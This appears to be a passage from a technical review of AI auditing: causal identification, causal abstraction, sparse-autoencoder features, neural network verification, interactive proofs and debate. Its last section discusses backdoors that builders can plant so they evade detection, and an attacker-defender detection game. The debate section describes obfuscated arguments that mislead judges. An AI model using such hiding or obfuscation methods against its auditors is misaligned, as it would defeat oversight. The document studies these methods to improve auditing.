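Without interventions or topic labels, the auditor could not have reached this conclusion. A second model, in which the topic affects refusals only through the feature, could refuse 66% of prompts when the feature is active and 7% when it isn't. Its logs would have the same bottom row, but forcing the feature on would produce about 664 refusals and forcing it off about 69. Because the same evidence fits two models with different effects, the effect is not identifiable from logs without topic labels, however many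 prompts they contain.

If the logs include topic labels, the auditor can calculate the feature's effect by averaging the refusal rates across topics, weighted by how common each topic is. With the feature on, this gives 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. The result is the same with the feature off, so the calculated effect is zero. This method works only if no other difference between prompts affects both the feature and refusals.

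If a network has no randomness, an auditor can't remove that assumption by comparing logged runs on the same prompt, because the feature always has the same value on that prompt. The standard identification theorems assume that every combination of observed values sometimes occurs. Complete logs of a neural network violate this, but interventions create the missing combinations.

### Calculating effects from observation

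An auditor can calculate some effects from observations even when there are hidden common causes. To do this, the auditor needs to know the causal graph, including which variables may share a hidden cause, and the graph may be difficult to learn.

In the 1990s Judea Pearl proposed the do-calculus, three rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about observations. *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects* (Tian and Pearl, 2002) gave an exact test for whether the effects of a single variable on all the others are identifiable. Shpitser and Pearl extended this to any set of causes and outcomes with the ID algorithm. They also proved that the three rules are enough to derive every identifiable effect, as did Huang and Valtorta, independently, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012). Both proofs first appeared in 2006. If every variable is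 observed, all effects are identifiable.

The ID algorithm first discards variables that cannot influence the outcome. It then divides the rest into groups linked by hidden common causes, derives a formula for each group, and combines the formulas. If it reaches a group that it cannot simplify or divide further, it returns "fail", and no other method can calculate the effect from the same graph and observations. The algorithm fails immediately on the refusal example without topic labels, because the feature may directly affect refusals and also shares a hidden cause with them.

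It succeeds if the logs also record a later feature through which the first one acts. Suppose a hidden topic affects feature X and refusals Y, X affects Y only by changing a later feature Z, and the topic affects Z only through X. This is known as the front-door graph. Writing do(X) for forcing X to a value, the algorithm returns

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_Z P(Z | X) Σ_X′ P(X′) P(Y | X′, Z).

The inner sum gives the refusal rate for each value of Z, averaged over the usual distribution of X, so that the topic's influence isn't mistaken for an effect of Z. The outer sum then uses the unconfounded effect of X on Z.

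For example, suppose X is active on half the prompts, and Z is active on 90% of prompts when X is active and 10% when it isn't. The model refuses 80% of prompts when both features are active, 60% when only X is, 40% when only Z is, and 20% when neither is. Averaged over X, the refusal rate is 60% with Z active and 40% with Z inactive. Forcing X on therefore gives a refusal rate of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%, and forcing it off gives 42%, so the causal effect is 16 percentage points. In the logs, the refusal rate is 78% when X is active and 22% when it isn't, a difference of 56 points.

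In a transformer, this calculation would often be unreliable, because X is likely to affect the output through paths in the residual stream that bypass Z.

Deciding whether a formula exists is fast. *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer, 2026) shows that for an identifiable effect in a graph of n variables, the algorithm calls itself at most 3 + k(n + 1) times, where k is less than n. With 100 variables, that is at most 10,002 calls, each of which takes polynomial time. Evaluating the formula can be much slower. A sum over 50 features that are each on or off has about 10¹⁵ terms, unless the formula can be simplified.

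### Why linear models are harder

The ID algorithm makes no assumptions about how strongly or in what way the variables affect one another. If the auditor can assume that every relationship is linear, more effects become identifiable, but working out which ones is harder.

Suppose X₁ affects X₂, which affects X₃, and a hidden cause affects both X₂ and X₃. The ID algorithm can't identify the effect of X₂ on X₃. But in a linear model, the covariance of X₁ with X₃ equals its covariance with X₂ multiplied by the effect of X₂ on X₃. If those covariances are 0.2 and 0.5, the effect is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Economists call X₁ an instrumental variable. The method fails only if X₁ and X₂ have zero covariance, in which case the data don't determine the effect.

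*On the Complexity of Identification in Linear Structural Causal Models* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) studies two versions of the general problem. One is to decide whether the graph determines the coefficients for almost all possible data, ignoring exceptions such as a covariance of exactly zero. The paper's algorithm for this version takes exponential time, while earlier general methods took doubly exponential time. The paper doesn't prove that this version is hard.

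The other version of the problem is to decide whether one particular table of covariances determines the coefficients uniquely. Dörfler and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution, which makes it coNP-hard. They take such a system and add a variable, which gives the system one obvious solution. Any other solution must come from the original equations. They then build a linear model whose possible coefficients correspond to the solutions of the extended system, so the coefficients are unique exactly when the original equations have no solution.

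*Efficient Symbolic Computations for Identifying Causal Effects* (2026) gives a faster method for auditors looking for a reasonably simple formula. If a formula exists with degree below a preset limit, the method finds one in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time.

These results matter to an auditor who fits a linear model to activation logs and wants to allow for hidden causes. If the auditor can intervene, changing X₂ and measuring what happens to X₃ is simpler.

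### Weights don't determine which variables to use

An auditor with the weights can see every unit and set it to any value, so hidden confounding between units is no longer a problem. But auditors usually want to know about things like the topic of a prompt or an intention to deceive, which are not units. The auditor has to define these in terms of activations, and the choice of definition can change the causal answer.

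Suppose a layer has two units, p and q, and the output y is their sum. If the auditor describes the layer by p and q, raising p by 1 while holding q fixed raises y by 1, so p has an effect. But p and the total s = p + q describe the layer equally well, because q = s − p. In this description, raising p while holding s fixed means lowering q by the same amount, so y doesn't change and p has no effect. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of redescription, which loses no information, a bijective translation. Both answers are correct, and they differ because the first holds q fixed while the second holds s fixed.

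Hidden confounding can also return when the auditor replaces units with learned features. These features usually leave out part of a layer's activation, and the omitted part may influence two later features at once.

### What causal abstraction requires

An auditor can use causal abstraction to test whether a proposed set of variables describes what the network does. Geiger and colleagues define it formally with two mappings. One, written τ, translates states of the network into states of a simpler causal model. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. For every intervention I in the permitted set, the mappings must satisfy

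τ(state of the network after I) = state of the simpler model after ω(I).

In the basic version, each variable in the simpler model has its own non-overlapping group of units. Many researchers think networks spread concepts across overlapping sets of neurons, so they first apply an invertible function, such as a rotation, to each layer's activations and then assign the resulting coordinates to variables.

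To test a mapping, the auditor patches the network and the simpler model in matching ways and compares their outputs. Suppose the task is to answer "yes" if two pairs of shapes both match or both don't, and "no" otherwise. A proposed algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches. If only the left pair matches, the answer is "no". The auditor then replaces the values of the coordinates that supposedly store the left comparison with their values from an input whose left pair doesn't match. According to the algorithm, the answer should change to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

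### How many explanations fit a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues checked whether only one explanation can meet standards like these. They considered every way of reading each neuron as a logic gate in the 85 perfect circuits from their small "exclusive or" network.

A neuron can often be read in more than one way. If a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its value is 0, 1 or 2. An auditor who counts 1 and 2 as "on" will call the neuron an "or" gate, while one who counts only 2 as "on" will call it an "and" gate. Méloux and colleagues kept only readings that were consistent from layer to layer and still found an average of 535.8 per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

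They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for groups of neurons that implement them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The causal test therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

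Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't count all of its explanations, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no valid circuits of this kind or at least 3,209. This is evidence that the problem also occurs in networks with more than a handful of units, although the classifier is tiny compared with a language model.

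### Mappings that fit almost any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that almost any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it, if the invertible function can be as complicated as the auditor likes.

The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer. For each possible output, every layer must have a state that leads to it. The network must be large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables. Finally, the network must solve the task, so its outputs match the algorithm's.

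Under these assumptions, a layer's activations identify exactly which input the network received. A sufficiently complicated function can therefore compute the values the algorithm's variables would have on that input. When the auditor changes one of those variables, the function can produce an activation that leads the network to the output the algorithm would give after that change. Because the function itself carries out the algorithm, a perfect match is almost no evidence of how the network solves the task.

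The theorem only shows that such functions exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can find them. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs and compared different kinds of mapping. With linear mappings, accuracy for the algorithm that compares each pair fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stores the two comparisons there. But nonlinear mappings gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The most complex mappings also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

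They then used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben went out. Ben gave a ticket to", where the answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear mappings matched this algorithm to models with random weights with 100% accuracy. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

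When Sutter and colleagues trained these mappings on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. A held-out set with the same names would not have revealed the problem. An auditor can therefore catch some empty explanations by testing a mapping on inputs that differ substantially from those used to fit it.

### Learned features depend on the random seed

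Sparse autoencoders learn a list of features from the activations, so the auditor doesn't have to propose an algorithm in advance. But the list isn't unique either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only tries to reconstruct the activations sparsely can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The activations contain only the sum of the two features, which can be split in many ways.

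Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the lists vary. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched features across the two autoencoders to make the matches as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both pointed in similar directions to its match's (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

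Autoencoders with about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while those with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An auditor who trains one autoencoder will therefore miss many features that another would find.

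Longer training increased the overlap, and so did an older autoencoder design that penalises the total size of the activations instead of allowing a fixed number of active features. Larger autoencoders overlapped less. Greater overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the features are closer to what the model uses, because two autoencoders that start from the same random weights would agree perfectly whether or not the model used their features.

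Auditors also can't easily tell from the usual quality scores whether the features reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. For a sample of features, a language model wrote a description of what each one responds to, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated it. Each feature's score measured how accurate these judgements were.

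Scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially larger models. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. This suggests that a network with random weights preserves enough information about individual words for an autoencoder to find features such as "the word 'lion'". Descriptions of these features can be accurate without showing that the model has learned anything.

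Heap and colleagues did find one difference. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few words. An auditor can likewise run an interpretability method on a randomised copy of the model and give little weight to any result that also appears there.

### When a non-unique explanation is good enough

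Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique. It can be useful if it correctly predicts what the model will do, or how the model will respond when someone changes an internal value, even if thousands of other explanations would work equally well. They cite a dispute about patching. Critics argued that some patches work by activating pathways that are normally dormant, and defenders replied that they could still use the resulting explanations to predict and control the model. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of sparse autoencoders, whose features they call a "pragmatically useful decomposition".

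This is a good reply when the auditor wants to change a behaviour and can test the result. If removing a feature stops a model from giving dangerous instructions on a wide range of prompts, it matters little that another autoencoder would have divided the activations differently. But two explanations that fit every test so far may predict different results in a new situation, so the auditor can rely on them only for inputs and interventions like those already tested.

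The reply is much weaker when the auditor wants to show that something is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none leads it to lie. But if a second autoencoder would find mostly different features, the lack of a deceptive feature in the first one's list is weak evidence that the model has none.

Extra assumptions can reduce the number of possible explanations. If the causal graph is known and has no hidden common causes, observations uniquely determine the effect of one variable on another, provided that all combinations of values occur. If the variables are the network's own units, the auditor can measure the effect directly by intervening on them, without these assumptions.

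No comparable assumption is known to single out one high-level explanation of a trained network. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons is not enough, since Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings already met that condition. They also found that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one, and they question whether an auditor should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit. They suggest a stricter test that requires an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

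The most common assumption is that the mappings are linear, which rules out the trivial matches that Sutter and colleagues constructed. In their largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most complex nonlinear mappings were nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that linear mappings detect something the model has learned. But these mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. Other research has found concepts that networks store nonlinearly, which a linear mapping could miss. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings only when the auditor has a reason to think the network stores the relevant concepts linearly.

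## Can an explanation be proved to hold for every input?

An explanation that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried. A proof would rule this out, and programs called verifiers can find such proofs for some networks. A verifier takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a description of the outputs that count as violations. It proves that no permitted input causes a violation, finds one that does (a counterexample), or runs out of time. The permitted set could contain every possible input, but it is usually a small region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one.

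### Why proofs are harder than counterexamples

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who developed an early verifier called Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is therefore coNP-complete. The difficulty comes from the translation of formulas into networks, with one complication. A verifier usually lets inputs take any value between 0 and 1, and fractions can appear to satisfy a contradictory formula. For example, no assignment satisfies

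(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b).

But if a and b are both ½, the units that detect false clauses all output zero, as they would if every clause were true. For example, the unit for the first clause outputs ReLU(1 − a − b) = ReLU(1 − ½ − ½) = 0.

A second output can exclude such inputs. It sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and a counterexample must keep the sum at zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems that encodes random formulas in a similar way. The networks have only one hidden layer, so keeping a network shallow doesn't make verification easy. Half the formulas are satisfiable, and the organisers know which, so the problems also reveal bugs in verifiers.

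### How a verifier works

If an auditor specifies whether each ReLU unit is on or off, the rest of the calculation is linear, and a standard algorithm can quickly check that case for counterexamples. But n units have 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so verifiers try to rule out many patterns at once by calculating bounds on each layer's values.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and computes

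p = ReLU(x)

q = ReLU(−x)

y = p + q

The auditor wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Since p and q are each at most 1, the simplest bound on y is 2, which is too high to prove this. The verifier can split the problem into two cases. If x is positive, q is zero, and if x is negative, p is zero, so y is at most 1 in both cases. This method of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

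Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Over this range, p never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and q never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1 on y. The lines reflect the fact that p and q can't both be large, but at x = 0 they still allow y to be 1 when it is really 0. Such imprecision builds up over many layers until the verifier has to split. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits can produce about a billion.

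### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools in 2025 all combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, and the runner-up solved 2,437.

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

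One entry was a deliberately simple program that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. At least on these problems, finding proofs required much more sophisticated methods than finding counterexamples.

The high success rates partly reflect the choice of problems. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but many have fewer than a million, and most of the image problems concern tiny changes to a single picture. One set of problems requires a guarantee over a system's whole range of states, but its networks have only two to six inputs and about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

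Verification can be slow even for networks trained to make it easier. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six such image classifiers, in which the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 5% of all the problems, and on 14% of those for one classifier.

An auditor also has to trust a verifier that reports a proof, because a reported proof is much harder to check than a counterexample. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the claimed proof unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

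Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers reason as if the network used exact arithmetic, so their guarantees may not cover borderline cases on a real computer. In 2025, some counterexamples caused a violation on one type of hardware but not on another.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits with guarantees. Testing faithfulness requires comparing a circuit with the full network, but a verifier can check only one network at a time, so they combined the circuit and the full network into one larger network and checked whether the two outputs could ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

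They certified two kinds of robustness. A circuit is input-robust if it stays within the tolerance on every input in a region around some sample inputs. It is patching-robust if it stays within the tolerance on the samples themselves, whatever values the removed components take from those they could have on inputs in a region. The second guarantee covers a range of replacements, so there is no need to choose between zeros, averages and patched values.

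The search removes components one at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can certify the smaller circuit. Finding the smallest circuit that is faithful on all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but this method covers only a small region of inputs and may not find the smallest circuit. The comparison method also removes components one at a time, but checks each removal only on the sample inputs.

| Task | Components in network | Checking samples: time | Components kept | Circuits that are input-robust | With verifier: time | Components kept |
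|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.3 seconds | 12.6 | 19% | 10 minutes | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.1 seconds | 28.9 | 28% | 17 minutes | 29.6 |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 0.2 seconds | 16.5 | 47% | 50 minutes | 19.2 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.01 seconds | 5.8 | 10% | 3 minutes | 6.8 |

A filter is a group of units that looks for the same pattern in every part of an image. All the circuits found with the verifier were input-robust and only slightly larger than the others. Patching robustness took up to 90 minutes per circuit. When Hadad and colleagues instead replaced the removed components with zeros or averages during the search, only 33% to 63% of the circuits were patching-robust.

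A guarantee over a larger region needs a larger circuit. For handwritten digits, when each pixel could change by up to 0.005, the certified circuits had an average of 14.5 of the network's 31 neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 0.05, they had 28.8, so they were barely simpler than the full network.

The comparison also depends on how strictly the circuit must match the network. The figures in the table are for a standard that limits how much the circuit's score for the correct answer can differ from the network's. Hadad and colleagues also tested a standard that requires only that the correct digit keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Under this standard, 73% of the circuits found by checking samples were robust, and they had about 5 neurons, compared with 12 for the certified ones.

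To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If adding components can never break a working circuit, every working circuit must include at least one member of each such group. The smallest circuit is then the smallest set that includes a member of every group. Knowing only some of the groups still gives a lower bound on its size. In some of their tests, the circuit from the simpler search matched this lower bound, which proved it was the smallest.

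Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components to a circuit is safe if the circuit has both kinds of robustness and if any mixture of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input. Real networks can violate the second condition. For example, no input activates both hidden units in the three-input network built from a formula.

### Models that are easier to explain

Proofs take much less computation for some types of network. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of input features that guarantees a decision even if the other features change within set limits. For an ordinary network, finding this set can take exponentially many verification queries. A neural additive model has a small network for each feature and adds their outputs, so a verifier can work out each feature's effect separately.

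Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant's score is at least zero, and an applicant scores 5.5. Changes to four features could lower the score by at most 4, 3, 1 and 1. If the auditor fixes the first feature, the others can lower the score by only 5, so this feature alone guarantees approval. An auditor who starts with all four fixed and tries to release them in order will release the first and third but must keep both the second and fourth to guarantee approval. The resulting explanation is twice as long as it needs to be.

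Once the verifier has ranked the features by their largest possible effect, the auditor only has to decide how many of the top features to fix. Binary search can find that number with about 10 queries for 1,000 features. Ranking the features also requires verification, but only of small networks with one input each. However, an additive model can't represent interactions between features, such as a debt that matters only if income is low.

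### Can auditors certify the features of a language model?

For language models, researchers have begun by verifying replacement networks, which are trained to stand in for part of a model using sparse (mostly inactive) features. Sparse autoencoders are one type, and transcoders, which each imitate one of the model's multi-layer perceptrons, are another. An auditor who reads these features learns about the model only if the replacement behaves like the part it replaces.

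Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether features stay the same when a sentence is reworded, using models from five families (GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen). They recorded the activations at one word for each sentence and for several paraphrases of it. They then took the smallest box that contained all these activations and searched it for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence.

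When the paraphrases replaced a single earlier word with a synonym, the search found points that kept roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features, depending on the model and type of replacement network. When a language model reworded the whole sentence, the number fell to roughly 5 to 14.

In one example, a user asks Gemma 2 how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features concern biology, which might lead an auditor to block the request. Ladner and Althoff considered changes such as replacing "someone" with "somebody" and found a point in the box where all four had dropped out of the top eight, though such a point need not correspond to any real sentence. The example therefore shows that the features are fragile, but it doesn't show that changing this word would fool an auditor.

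Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the largest error that a replacement network could make anywhere in the box. They also searched the box for points with large errors, so the true maximum lies between the largest error they found and the verifier's bound. In GPT-2, they found a substantial gap between the replacement networks and the model at every layer. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier proved that the error was typically below 1 in every coordinate, but paraphrasing can change the model's own activations by about as much. Both the bounds and the largest errors found by the search grew in later layers, so loose bounds alone can't explain the trend.

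These checks took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. They are feasible because each replacement network has just one hidden layer, although that layer can be very wide. Ladner and Althoff also certified bounds for a Llama autoencoder with 131,072 features.

### Training for easier verification

A developer can train a replacement network to have a smaller worst-case error. In verification-aware training, the training program calculates a set that contains every error the replacement could make in the box, and penalises the replacement if that set is large. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, this reduced the certified error bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which should make the features easier to read.

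The remaining bound was large, with a median of about 50, while paraphrasing typically moved the model's activations by only about 0.7 in any coordinate. The true worst-case error may be much smaller than the bound. Whether training helped depended on the size of the box. Training reduced the median bound from 320 to 95 when Ladner and Althoff allowed every coordinate to change by 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 when they allowed a change of only 0.01.

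Even after training, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would remain in the top 20 throughout the box. This may reflect the model's behavior rather than a flaw in the replacement network. The model changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases, and an accurate replacement should change when the model does.

None of these guarantees covers a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from activations they had recorded, so they did not prove that every paraphrase stays inside it. They hope to connect the layers by proving that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's box. For the layer-6 autoencoder, the boxes are still about five times too small. Even a complete proof of this kind would cover only paraphrases of particular sentences, and a replacement network could still lack a feature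 for something dangerous.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

So far the auditor has used a verifier to check an explanation. An explanation can also help prove something about the network, such as a minimum level of accuracy over all inputs. Running the network on every input would prove this, but the proof would usually be very long. If the auditor understands how the network works, a shorter proof may be possible.

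Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it. An auditor can therefore compare the attention given to the numbers in only 4,096 pairs and calculate when a smaller number could draw enough attention to cause an error.

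Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave better accuracy guarantees. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee can therefore be used to measure how good an explanation is. A vague explanation, or one that leaves out an important part of the network, won't lead to a short proof of a strong guarantee.

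The main obstacle is the small errors that an explanation leaves out. Suppose 1,000 components each add an unexplained error of up to 0.01. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total will usually be around 0.3 or less. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which could give a total of 10. The auditor can explain the errors in more detail, which makes the proof longer, or accept a weaker guarantee.

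In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later extended the method to other small networks, trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. They used their explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, three times as fast as checking every input. But there are only 14,400 possible inputs, so checking them all was already easy.

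### Getting help from an untrusted prover

An auditor who can't find a proof might ask a more powerful AI system for help. But the auditor may not trust that system, and the proof may be too long to read. In an interactive proof, the auditor instead asks the system a series of random questions that it would almost certainly fail to answer consistently if its claim were false.

Around 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that this works even for counting a formula's solutions. The formula behind the three-input network, (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), has four. The auditor first rewrites it as a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false:

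[1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)] × [1 − x₁(1 − x₃)]

The prover sums this polynomial over all values of x₂ and x₃, leaving x₁ as a variable. An honest prover gets 2 + x₁ − x₁². This equals 2 when x₁ is either 0 or 1, so the auditor can confirm that the total is 4.

To claim falsely that there are five solutions, the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2 + 2x₁ − x₁², which gives 2 when x₁ is 0 and 3 when x₁ is 1. The auditor then picks a random value for x₁, say 3. The correct polynomial gives −4 and the false one gives −1, so the prover must defend another false total with one variable fewer. After two more rounds, every variable has a random value, and the auditor can calculate the answer directly. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points, so if the auditor chooses from a billion values, using arithmetic modulo a large prime, a false claim has almost no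 chance of passing.

Shamir extended this result to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include proving that no counterexample exists and finding the smallest globally faithful circuit. The auditor's work stays manageable, but an honest prover may have to do an exponential amount of work. For a network with 300 binary inputs, the general method requires sums over about 10⁹⁰ inputs, which no AI system could calculate directly. The auditor also has to express the question in exact mathematical terms, which is difficult for a question like whether a model intends to deceive.

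In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Suppose one debater claims that a particular circuit is faithful on every input. To refute this, the other only needs to name an input where the circuit fails, which the judge can check by running the circuit and the network once each. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get correct answers to the same very broad class of problems as the verifier in an interactive proof.

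Real debaters won't play perfectly, because finding the input where a circuit fails can be NP-hard. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, so it doesn't have to identify the false one. If 1 in 100 claims is false and neither debater can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities, and the debate continues with that claim. The paper proves that,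 under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

One of these assumptions is stability, which means that very small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer. An auditor can't assume stability when the claim is about every input, because a single rare trigger, such as a password, is enough to make the claim false.

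## What if the model was built to hide something?

The hard instances in the theorems on circuits are built from formulas and graphs, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. But a builder who wants to defeat an audit can deliberately choose a worst-case instance. Auditing exercises, in which one team plants an objective for another to find, test only particular ways of hiding something, so success in them doesn't guarantee that an audit would catch every method a builder might try.

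*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own data, but it will probably miss a flaw that affects only very rare applications. Such a flaw could be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the builder. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient method, even one that uses the model's weights and training data.

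That result concerns an auditor who has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor. An auditor who monitors a model in use has an easier task, because they only have to judge the current input.

### The detection game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

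1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution supplies the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

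The defender can win half the time by guessing. It also has the function's complete description, which for a network includes the weights, and can run the function on more random inputs.

The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger, or the game could be unwinnable for the defender. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input, and all inputs are equally likely. If f is chosen first, it will almost always output 0 on the trigger, so the attacker can change that output only by switching to the function that outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore flag any input with output 1. But if the attacker saw the trigger first, they could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. The defender would then almost always see an output of 0, whichever function they were given, and could only guess.

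A real builder may be able to choose the trigger, so a defence that wins this game could still fail in practice.

### When the defender can win

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends mainly on the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, functions that output 1 when a number exceeds some cutoff have VC dimension 1, because none of them can output 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger.

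Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class with VC dimension d, the defender's chance of losing is at most proportional to dε. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can spread the distribution evenly over d inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible, choose a pattern at random, and flip the output on the trigger. The new pattern is just as likely as the old one, so the defender learns nothing from it.

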